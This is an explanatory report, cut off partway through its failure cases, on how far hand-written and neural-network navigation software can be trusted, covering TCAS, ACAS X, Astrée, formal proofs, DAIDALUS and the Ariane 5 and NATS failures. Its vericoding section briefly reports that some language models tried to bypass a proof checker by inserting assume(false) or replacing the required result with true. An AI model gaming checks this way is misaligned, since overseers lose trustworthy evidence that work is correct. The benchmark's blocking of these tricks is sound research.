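# How far hand-written navigation software and trained neural networks can be trusted, and what verification can show

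## How a hand-written navigator and a trained one are made

Engineers usually split navigation software into four parts. Position-finding merges satellite fixes, motion-sensor readings and maps into one estimate of where the vehicle is. Perception turns camera images or radar echoes into a list of objects around it. Path planning searches for a route that the vehicle can follow. Collision avoidance is the last resort for preventing a crash when the plan has gone wrong.

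Navigation software can be built in two ways. Engineers can write code by hand, deciding what the software should do in each situation and expressing those decisions as explicit program logic that another person can read line by line. This report also counts code typed by a language model as hand-written, because its logic can be read in the same way. Alternatively, engineers can collect example inputs with the right answers attached and have an optimisation program adjust the numbers in a general-purpose formula until its answers come close to the examples. The formula is a neural network, and the adjusted numbers are its weights. A trained network is one whose weights no longer change in use. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, compares European and American policy.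 It reports that aviation regulators intend to start with such "learned" systems and leave "learning" ones, whose weights keep changing in use, for later.

The choice between the two depends a good deal on the task. Nobody has managed to write rules for recognizing a pedestrian from pixels, so developers mostly use networks for perception and hand-written code for route search. Collision avoidance between aircraft is unusual because it has been implemented both ways, so the two can be compared on the same task.

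### From a requirement to a line of code

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, calculates their distance from how long the reply takes, and reads their altitude from the reply. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest. If a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". If the danger increases, they hear an instruction such as "climb, climb" 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

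The software simulates both a climb and a descent. Each simulation assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The software chooses the direction that gives more separation, then picks the smallest change of vertical speed that still achieves the required separation.

Each of those steps implements a requirement that somebody could state in a sentence. For example, an intruder counts as a vertical threat only if it is close in altitude now and will still be close when the two aircraft are nearest each other. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reproduces the fragment of TCAS logic that implements this requirement, which begins `IF (ITF.A LT G.ZTHR)`. Here `ITF.A` is the present altitude difference, `LT`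 means "less than" and `G.ZTHR` is a threshold. A second test applies the same threshold to the predicted vertical miss distance, and if both hold, the program sets a flag. Slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, give the threshold for a traffic advisory as 850 or 1,200 feet. An auditor can therefore match the requirement to a line of code and a specific number. Engineers call this traceability, and aviation's software standards assume it.

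The overall TCAS procedure is fairly simple, but Kochenderfer and colleagues call its details very complex, with heuristics accumulated to handle sensor noise, slow pilots and several intruders at once. The rules all assume that pilots respond after five seconds with a quarter-g acceleration, but recorded radar data show that real pilots often behave differently. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts were nuisance alerts, issued during normal procedures with no collision risk.

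### A table that nobody wrote

For the replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), engineers instead wrote a model of the problem and had a computer derive the behaviour from it. The model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the two aircraft can be in, the advisories available in each state, the probability of each next state given the advisory, and a penalty for each outcome. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for issuing or reversing an alert.

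The computer then solves the model by dynamic programming. It starts from the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards in time, computing for each state and advisory:

`expected cost = cost of the advisory now + Σ (probability of next state × expected cost of next state)`

The best advisory in a state is the one with the lowest expected cost. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that an early version for climbs and descents, with up to 10 million states, took about ten minutes to solve on a desktop computer and filled about 300 MB.

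Nobody wrote the entries in that table, and some of them surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For instance, when an intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the optimal policy can be to delay the alert briefly to see which aircraft ends up higher, which no rule in TCAS did. The delay follows from the model's probabilities and penalties, but someone reading the model would not easily have guessed it.

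This makes the table hard to classify. *ACAS X*, an overview page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes the whole family as using machine learning, although the procedure above fits no weights to examples of correct advisories. The table is as fixed and exact as code, and anyone can look up any entry, but it doesn't include the reason for the entry.

It also grew with ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, which adds turns to the purely vertical advisories of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision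 Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still took up over 2 GB, while existing avionics had room for perhaps 120 MB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the team looked for a smaller representation. Hardware has not closed the gap since then. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of the latest variants of one flight management computer at 512 MB.

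### One rule, written twice

The smaller representation was a neural network, which consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

A toy example shows how this relates to code. Let `t` be the seconds until closest approach and `h` the vertical gap in feet, and suppose the requirement is to alert when `t` is under 25 and `h` is under 600. (The numbers are invented.) As code:

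```
if t < 25 and h < 600:
    alert
```

As a network with three ReLU units:

```
u1 = ReLU(25 - t)
u2 = ReLU(t - 25)
u3 = ReLU(0.05*h - t - 5)
y  = u1 - u2 - u3          (alert if y > 0)
```

With 20 seconds left and a gap of 300 feet, the units output 5, 0 and 0, so `y` is 5 and the alert sounds. If the gap is 700 feet instead, the third unit's output rises to 10, so `y` drops to −5 and the alert does not sound. The two versions give the same result for every possible `t` and `h`.

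But the number 600 is only implicit in the network, as (25 + 5) ÷ 0.05. Lengthening the time limit to 30 seconds takes a change to one number in the code. In the network, changing 25 to 30 in the first unit raises the time limit to only 27.5 seconds and also raises the altitude limit to 700 feet. The correct edit changes all three units. A person designed this three-unit network. The first network fitted to the ACAS Xu table had about 600,000 adjustable numbers, and no person chose any of them.

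### How the weights get their values

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. The engineers need a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is as a single number. They usually choose the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's score and the right score, averaged over many examples. Because the network is a chain of simple operations, the training program can use calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats with another batch of examples. Each step changes a weight `w` to `w − η × ∂L/∂w`, where `L` is the loss and `η` sets the size of the step.

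Julian and colleagues trained the ACAS Xu network on the table itself, passing through it 1,200 times in batches of 65,536 states, which took four days on four graphics processors. Training with the ordinary squared error gave accurate scores, but the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error is enough to swap them. Where the table called for a turn, a network trained this way picked the same turn only 72–74% of the time. The team therefore used a loss function that penalized underrating the best advisory or overrating the others more than the opposite errors, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. The requirement to give the same advice as the table was built into this loss function, and through it influenced all the network's weights.

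The finished network occupied 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and differed from the table on the best advisory in 2% of states. It was fifty times slower to evaluate than the table. To speed up evaluation, the team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that each lookup runs only one. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, which are stored in a file and stay fixed after training.

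In ten million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is a difference of about 21 near mid-air collisions in some 1,470, which could be due to chance. But the networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the networks' good performance to the way their output varies continuously between grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest one. The networks are still used only in research, and the certified logic is still the table.

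### Deterministic but hard to predict

Training a neural network involves chance, in the starting weights and in the shuffling of examples, but running a frozen network of the ACAS Xu kind does not. The network multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, and the same input gives the same output every time on the same machine. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of trained models "neither random nor unpredictable". They add that moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft's can introduce small discrepancies, so the determinism belongs to a particular piece of software on a particular piece of hardware. Every weight can also be read, even though networks are often called black boxes, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say there is no direct link from a weight to a requirement.

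Determinism is different from predictability. Engineers can call a system predictable if a person who knows it could say in advance what it will do with a new input, or what effect a change to the system will have. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write that networks offer no deterministic guarantees, but the problem they then describe, that a small change in the input may produce a wrong or inconsistent advisory, is one of predictability.

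To save computing time in the ACAS Xu networks, Julian and colleagues tried deleting the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retraining after each cut. By the time they had deleted 60% of the connections, the error rate had doubled, and the changes in the advice were "sporadic and global". Such changes are to be expected, since a weight in an early layer affects the calculations in every later layer.

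Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published networks with the table, state by state. The networks matched the table 92–99% of the time where it gives no alert, but only 57–70% of the time where it calls for a manoeuvre. These figures are far worse than those from 2018, but the two sets should not be compared directly. The 2026 comparison used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, whereas the original team had 120 million states in all, so the published networks may come from a different edition of the table, which may explain some of the disagreement. The gap between the two kinds of state still matters, because states without an alert make up most of the table, and an average over all of it can look excellent while the network does poorly in the states where an aircraft has to turn.

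Hand-written code isn't necessarily predictable either. TCAS contains many rules meant to discourage advisories that send an aircraft through the other's altitude, and many meant to discourage reversals. Kochenderfer and colleagues still found simulated encounters in which it issued both, one straight after the other.

### Systems that are partly both

The distinction between code and networks can also blur. Boniol and colleagues re-encoded the table's advisories exactly, rather than approximating them, as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and generated a C program from the graph. Each of their five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, compared with about 0.5 MB for the matching networks. They checked the program against every entry. It keeps only the winning advisory and drops the scores, so it cannot handle several intruders at once. The program's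 logic is explicit and a person can read it line by line, but it is about 1.5 million lines long, so nobody will read it all.

The ACAS Xu networks depend on ordinary code. The original table contained an abrupt penalty for declaring "clear of conflict" while an advisory was active and the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks are bad at reproducing sudden jumps, and this one caused widespread errors. Julian and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the training data, calculated it separately with a few lines of trigonometry, and added it to the network's output. Conventional software also filters noisy sensor readings to produce the position estimates that the networks take as input. Other designs keep part of the table and use it wherever the network disagrees with it.

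Most deployed systems that use a trained network combine it with hand-written code, typically using the network for perception and code for much of the later processing. The draft joint European and American standard described by Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore treats a model and its input and output processing as one unit to be assured.

### Verification, validation and trust

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Verification means showing that the system meets it. Validation means showing that the specification is what the real task needs. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data held back to tune a model, which is a different thing.)

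ACAS X shows why both are necessary. The table is the specification for the networks, so verification means comparing the networks with the table. That comparison can't show whether the table itself is right. In the 2012 tests, the new logic issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but over a third more when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. The computer had solved its model correctly, but the engineers had left parallel approaches out of the model, judging that they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. Only replaying realistic traffic exposed the problem, which a network that matched the table perfectly would also have had.

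Trustworthiness is how much reliance the evidence warrants, but people may feel more or less trust than that. Kuchar and Drumm worried that false alarms would lead pilots to lose trust in TCAS and ignore it. After a run of needless alerts, a crew may hesitate at one that matters, even if the system is as reliable as when it was installed. People can also trust software too much. Readable code tends to inspire confidence because somebody could check it, even if nobody has.

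## How navigation code is inspected and proved correct

A simple braking rule is enough to show what engineers can do with explicit code. Suppose a delivery robot is driving straight towards an obstacle. Its controller runs every `T` seconds and chooses between accelerating at rate `a` and braking at rate `b`. The requirement is that the robot may accelerate for one cycle only if it could still stop in time afterwards. With `v` for the present speed and `d` for the distance to the obstacle, the code could look like this:

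```
travel = v*T + a*T*T/2;
stop   = (v + a*T)*(v + a*T) / (2*b);
if (travel + stop <= d) accel = a;
else                    accel = -b;
```

The first line calculates how far the robot travels during one cycle of acceleration, and the second calculates the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 m/s, with `a` = 2 m/s², `b` = 5 m/s² and `T` = 0.5 s, the robot travels 5.25 m and then needs 12.1 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 17.35 m away.

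### Tracing requirements to lines and back

Reviewers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and check every term, including details that are easy to miss, such as whether `d` is in metres and how old the measurement is. They also trace each line back to the requirement it serves. Tracing both ways reveals missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

The last line of the braking code is an example, because the requirement covers when the robot may accelerate but not what it should do otherwise, and the programmer chose full braking. Someone now has to decide whether that was right, since a robot that brakes hard whenever the gap gets a little short will surprise whoever is behind it. Engineers also link each test to a requirement and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

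Tracing depends on the skill of the people who do it. They trace requirements one at a time, so they can miss faults that arise when requirements interact, such as the crossing advisories and reversals that TCAS sometimes issued in a row. Tracing is also slow. The Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris wrote in *Astrée* that testing campaigns and human analysis "hardly scale up within reasonable costs" as flight software grows.

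### Analysing every run at once

Abstract interpretation runs the code on ranges of numbers, whereas a test runs it on one set of numbers. Suppose the robot's speed can be anything from 0 to 15 m/s and its braking rate anything from 2 to 8 m/s², with `a` and `T` as before. Then `travel` lies between 0.25 and 7.75 m, `stop` lies between 0.06 and 64 m, and their sum is at most 71.75 m. One pass covers every combination of speed and braking rate in these ranges, and also shows that the division is safe, because `2*b` is never below 4. If `b` came from a sensor that could report zero grip, its range would start at 0 and the analyser would warn of a possible division by zero.

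Loops need an extra step, because flight-control code repeats the same cycle millions of times. If a variable's range grows from [0, 1] to [0, 2] to [0, 3] on successive passes, the analyser jumps to a much wider range, a step called widening, instead of following the growth to the end. It then checks whether another pass stays within that range. If so, the range holds for every later cycle too.

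The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones, partly because separate ranges don't record how variables relate. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example in which the variable `B` records whether `X` is zero, and the program divides by `X` only if `B` is false. The division is always safe, but an analyser that kept only a separate range for each variable would raise an alarm. Astrée, which the Paris school developed for embedded C programs, tracks this particular link. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Astrée is sound by design, so it warns about every possible error of the kinds it covers, but some of its warnings are false alarms.

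Delmas and Souyris describe how much work those alarms can create. The control program they analysed had about 200,000 lines of C and over 10,000 global variables, and each analysis took about six hours on a PC. The first run produced 467 alarms. To investigate one, an engineer worked backwards from the suspect line, noting the calculated range of each variable, until some range grew abruptly for no good reason.

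Some of the alarms came from a single routine whose output range was about 200 times wider than its input range. Astrée's developers added a setting that made it widen less often, and 327 alarms remained. Many of these came from a function that interpolates in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbours in the table that the engineers examined always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had merged all positions in the table into one range, so it calculated that the difference could be zero. Setting it to analyse each position separately cut the count to 11.

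One of the 11 was real. The code checked that two input registers each held at least 25, then divided by their sum. But the program had to treat these inputs as values that can change at any moment, so both registers might have dropped to zero between the check and the division. A person reading the lines in order could easily miss that. The engineers eventually reduced the count to zero.

Astrée had its first industrial success in November 2003, when it proved the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, free of run-time errors in 80 minutes. For the larger A380, IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that the analysis took 14 hours and produced no false alarms. The tool also accounts for rounding, which ordinary algebra ignores. In one of the school's examples, a program adds 10²¹ to a number near 10³⁸, subtracts 10²¹ from the same number, and then subtracts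 the second result from the first. The answer should be 2 × 10²¹, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.

Proving that code is free of run-time errors rules out only faults such as division by zero, overflow and reading past the end of an array. If somebody had typed `>=` for `<=` in the braking code, the robot would accelerate exactly when it was too close, and the code would still pass. Astrée can also check conditions that engineers write into the program, but only the ones they think of. For some time, industrial tools also could not handle programs that run several tasks at once, and Miné and Delmas presented an extension called AstréeA to analyze them.

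### Why no tool can settle every question

Better engineering will not eliminate false alarms entirely. Suppose a tool could always determine correctly whether a program can ever divide by zero. If a final line that divides by zero were added to any program containing no division, the new program would divide by zero exactly when the original finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm decides, for every program, any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

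Engineers can often accept this because they need a tool to work only on their own program, which they can write so that the tool can analyze it. For example, Astrée accepts only C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, restrictions that much embedded software meets anyway. Engineers can also do without completeness, the ability to settle every question given enough time. Checking the occasional false alarm from a sound tool takes some time, but that is better than relying on a tool that sometimes misses an error, which could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

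The theorem still has practical consequences. According to École Normale Supérieure, one false alarm per hundred operations would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, so Astrée's developers tuned it to one family of programs. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, in which case the supplier has to adapt the tool.

### Proving the braking rule

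To show that the robot never hits the obstacle, separate ranges for speed and distance are not enough. A high speed is fine at a long distance and fatal at a short one, so the proof needs a statement that links the two. Such a statement is called an invariant if it is true at the start and every cycle keeps it true. Finding one usually takes some insight, which a person can supply where an automatic tool gets stuck. For the braking rule, the invariant is that the robot can always still stop within the distance it has left:

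`v²/(2b) ≤ d`

The robot starts at rest, so the left side is zero and the invariant is true. Suppose the invariant is true at the beginning of some cycle. If the robot brakes for `t` seconds, its remaining distance and its stopping distance both shrink by `vt − bt²/2`, so it can still stop in time. If the robot accelerates, the code has already checked that `travel + stop` is at most `d`. This means that `stop`, the stopping distance after the cycle, is at most `d − travel`, the remaining distance, so the invariant still holds. Partway through the cycle, the robot has travelled less far and is moving more slowly than at the end, so the invariant holds then too.

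The invariant therefore holds after any number of cycles. Since a stopping distance is never negative, the distance to the obstacle never drops below zero.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved the same rule for a robot that drives along curves. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine the step-by-step decisions of software with the continuous motion of a vehicle. Their condition is the inequality above, rearranged and with "less than" in place of "at most", so that the robot stops with a gap to spare. The speeds, braking rates and cycle times remain symbols in the proof, so one theorem covers all their values.

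Moving obstacles make safety harder to define, since a pedestrian can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot passively safe if it never collides while it is moving. If obstacles may approach at up to 1 m/s, their formula raises the 17.35 m in the example to 20.05 m. A passively safe robot could still stop right in front of a vehicle that has no room to brake, so the team also proved a stricter version that leaves others enough room to brake. Because a robot that never moves would satisfy all these theorems, they proved separately that the robot can reach its waypoints.

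On ice, the robot's brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s², so accelerating for one cycle and then stopping takes 35.5 m instead of 17.35 m. But the code still contains `b` = 5, so if the obstacle is 20 m away, the check passes and the robot accelerates. Half a second later it is moving at 11 m/s with 14.75 m left. The controller then brakes, but the robot hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s.

Every step of the proof is still correct, but the theorem only covers robots that can brake at the rate `b`, and on ice this robot can't brake at 5 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues note that verification can show that the model contains no bugs, but not that it is realistic. Their theorem is also about a mathematical model of the controller rather than a program. They cite a separate project that proved a C program correctly implements the algorithm their model is based on, and they present the two results as complementary.

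### Arguing part by part

The braking code gets `d` from other software, perhaps a module that processes laser measurements. The proof relies on only one guarantee about that module, that the reported distance is never greater than the true one, and not on how the module works. The people who write the sensor module can check that guarantee separately. If they change the laser, they have to check it again, but the braking proof remains valid. Programmers call such a guarantee a contract, and when code is well separated, they can build a large argument out of many small ones.

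Proofs can be reused in the same way. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a controller that picks manoeuvres from a dictionary and uses safety proofs to decide which ones it may combine.

Writing a neural network in C doesn't give each layer a contract to be checked against, because nobody can usually say what one layer is supposed to achieve on its own. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight automatic software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The wrong verdicts are a reminder that verifiers are programs and can have bugs.

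### Safe regions for ACAS X

The ACAS X table has no line-by-line logic to trace, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked it another way in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked with the development team and defined a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds of the two aircraft at which following the advisory can't lead to a near mid-air collision. They proved the regions correct and then compared the table with them.

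A near mid-air collision here means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the model assumes that the pilot responds within a fixed delay and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. In the slowest permitted response, the aircraft follows a parabola and then a straight line. An intruder that stays far enough below or to the side of that path is no danger.

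The team wrote each region down in two ways. One formula refers to every future moment, which makes it convenient for proofs, and the other consists of inequalities that a computer can check with simple arithmetic. In KeYmaera, they proved that the two are equivalent. They also proved a safety theorem, which in words runs roughly as follows:

```
if the aircraft start in a safe region, then after any number of rounds of
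   (issue a new advisory that is safe, or keep the old one;
    the pilot responds; both aircraft move)
there has been no near mid-air collision
```

The safe region serves the same purpose here as the stopping distance did for the robot. Having two equivalent formulas also makes the model easier to change. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper on rewriting such models without losing their proofs, derives the theorem with the second formula from the one proved with the first.

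The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, Jeannin and colleagues found counterexamples at 2.3% of them, or about 15 billion points. At these points the table's advisory was outside its safe region, although some other advisory would have been inside. The other 97.7% includes points at which no advisory could be shown to be safe, so it is not a safety rate.

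In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending just as fast. If neither pilot did anything, they would be at the same altitude after 12 seconds and about 1,000 feet apart vertically when one passed over the other. The table advises the first pilot not to climb. The first aircraft levels off, the other keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 67 feet of each other vertically. The team attributed this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

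A counterexample shows a possible collision that may not happen in practice, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. The real system reconsiders its advice every second and can reverse or strengthen it. Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to correct itself in many of the cases they had found.

Even for the points that passed, the model assumes perfect sensors, straight flight by both aircraft, and an intruder without its own collision-avoidance system. The comparison also covered only the grid points, while the real system interpolates between them and can produce an advisory that is not the best one at any of the surrounding points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that checking the implementation directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, and calls this infeasible. This later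 paper keeps the safe regions but relaxes the assumption about the intruder, which may now act in ways that make a collision more likely.

### DAIDALUS: proving the algorithm, testing the code

NASA's DAIDALUS is a software library for drones that tells the remote pilot which headings, speeds and climb rates would bring the drone too close to other traffic. Unlike the ACAS X table, it consists of explicit algorithms. In *DAIDALUS*, Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues explain how NASA specified these algorithms and proved them correct in PVS, an interactive theorem prover.

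The whole library depends on a definition of "too close". With the default settings, two aircraft are no longer "well clear" if they are within 450 feet vertically and also either within 4,000 feet horizontally or less than 35 seconds from being so, on courses that will bring them that close. The time is calculated by a formula borrowed from TCAS, which for two aircraft flying straight at each other is

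`time = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)`

where `r` is the distance between them and `D` is 4,000 feet. At a closing speed of 500 feet per second, the formula gives 38.4 seconds at 20,000 feet, so the aircraft are still well clear. At 18,000 feet it gives 34.2 seconds, and they aren't.

NASA's researchers proved several properties of the definition of "well clear" before anybody relied on it. One is that both aircraft always reach the same conclusion about whether they are well clear. Another is that if neither manoeuvres, they are too close for at most one continuous period, which, according to slides from NASA (2024), means that an alert will not vanish and then come back. NASA reports that these properties ruled out two of the three definitions under consideration, so proof, which is usually used for verification, helped here with validation.

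The theorems about the algorithms are equally specific. One states that DAIDALUS marks a heading as a conflict exactly when turning to it would bring the drone too close to another aircraft within the software's look-ahead time. This rules out both missed conflicts and false ones, but the theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight at constant speed and that the reported positions are correct. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, describe a later addition that deals with sensor errors.

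Another limitation is that the proofs apply to PVS models, while drones run Java or C++ code. NASA tested this code against the models instead of proving it correct. The team ran the models and the code on 95 difficult encounters of about 180 time steps each. To compare the ranges of headings, speeds and climb rates, it checked 400 random points per range and counted a disagreement if more than 1% of them differed. The code and the models disagreed in fewer than 0.1% of the steps. This is good evidence that the code matches the models, but weaker evidence for encounters unlike those 95.

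### When a language model writes the code

Proving most software correct has been impractical because it takes far more human work than programming does. Language models may change that, since they can write both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by giving models formal specifications with the program and proof left blank. A model filled in the blanks, a proof checker examined the result, and any error messages went back to the model. On most tasks, the model had five attempts.

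The success rates depended heavily on the language. At least one of the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, which both do much of the proving automatically, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to guide the proof. The best single model solved 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. On an older set of tasks, which supplied the program and required only the proof, the best single model's success rate had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. These rates are probably out of date, because the models tested date from 2025 and developers have released stronger ones since. The tasks were also small, typically solvable in under 100 lines, whereas the Airbus program had 200,000.

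A proof can count even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it, because the checker applies the same fixed rules to every proof. Even a careless or malicious author makes no difference as long as the checker works and the author can't change what has to be proved. Bursuc and colleagues blocked two ways in which some models attempted to bypass the checker. Some inserted `assume(false)`, which makes the checker accept a contradiction from which anything follows, and some replaced the required result with `true`, which is trivial to prove.

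The proof depends on the checker, the compiler and processor that translate and run the program, any assumptions about the physical world, and, above all, the specification. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so the proofs were valid but did not prove what people had wanted.

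If the specification requires only that a robot starting from rest never hits a stationary obstacle, a one-line program that always brakes satisfies it, and a checker will accept the proof. The checker compares the program only with the formal specification, so a person still has to notice anything the specification leaves out. A person would spot the problem at once in a specification that short, but perhaps not in one that runs to hundreds of lines. When Bursuc and colleagues added plain-language descriptions of the purpose to one group of tasks, success rates did not significantly improve.

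## Why navigation code that passed its checks still fails

The robot in the braking example hit the obstacle when driving on ice, even though the proof about its code was correct. Real navigation software has failed in similar ways after passing the checks its makers required.

Navigation code that passed its checks can still fail for four main reasons. The code may contain an implementation error, meaning it does something its specification doesn't allow. The specification may be wrong, so that code which follows it still causes harm. A good specification can also become wrong when the environment changes, usually because someone reuses the software in new conditions. Finally, a hardware fault can stop the machine from carrying out the code as written. A proof addresses only implementation errors, because it assumes a correct specification, an unchanged environment and working hardware.

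### Ariane 5: a number too large for its storage

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which calculate the rocket's orientation and velocity from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Both ran the same software, which was nearly the same as on Ariane 4. The part that aligned the sensors before launch served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown to be restarted quickly.

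The alignment routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 could not reach that limit in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

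Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could fail, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that later failed, because the processor had a workload limit of 80% and they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

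A sound range analyser would have flagged the conversion, unless someone had given it Ariane 4's limits. But the engineers had already identified the risk in their own analysis and dismissed it. A failed test would have been harder to dismiss. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem. The project simulated complete flights, but used software models instead of the two real units.

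The navigation code had worked on Ariane 4, and it failed on Ariane 5 mainly because the environment had changed. The specification was also wrong to require a navigation unit to shut down after an error. Shutting down makes sense when one unit breaks and the other is healthy, but a software error affects both units at once because they run the same code.

### Rockwell Collins: a right turn that became a left turn

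A flight management system steers an aircraft along procedures stored in a database. For an abandoned landing, the procedure might be to climb to 4,000 feet and then turn right onto a course of 356°. The direction of the turn can matter a great deal if there is high ground to the left.

According to Rockwell Collins' *Operator Bulletin 0166-17R2* (2017), if the crew changed the 4,000 feet in such a procedure to 4,200, the system deleted the instruction to turn right and calculated the shortest turn instead. In the bulletin's example, that turn was to the left. An aircraft heading 160°, for instance, has to turn 196° to the right to reach that course, but only 164° to the left. The same thing could happen when the crew used temperature compensation, which adjusts the altitudes in a procedure because altimeters read too high in very cold air.

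Nav Canada, which runs Canada's air traffic services, came across the fault during an inspection flight. According to the FAA (2020), the inspectors saw a wrong turn on the map and assumed the error was only in the display. Rockwell Collins then found the error in the software. AIN's *Citing Safety, Collins Zaps 10K Approaches from Navdata* (2017) reports that the company withdrew about 10,000 approaches, roughly 35% of those in its databases.

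The code discarded the turn direction when an altitude was edited. The missing requirement, that editing an altitude must never change the direction of a turn, is easy to state. Engineers could have tried to prove it for all procedures, or tested it by editing each stored altitude and comparing the turns before and after.

Of the five failures, this one is closest to an implementation error, because the stored procedure specified a right turn and the software turned left. But the FAA calls it a design error. If the company's own requirements called for discarding the turn direction after an edit, the specification was wrong, and a proof would have confirmed that the code matched it.

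### The UK flight-plan system: two waypoints with one name

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control. According to The Stack, the system had handled more than 15 million plans since its operator, NATS, began using it in September 2018.

The system has to extract the part of each route that lies in UK airspace. According to Computer Weekly's account of the NATS report, the software found the point where the flight entered UK airspace and then looked for the point where it left. The plan didn't list an exit point, which the rules allow, so the software searched for the nearest waypoint beyond the exit. That was missing too, so it tried the next one and matched it to a different waypoint with the same identifier, about 4,000 nautical miles from the right one.

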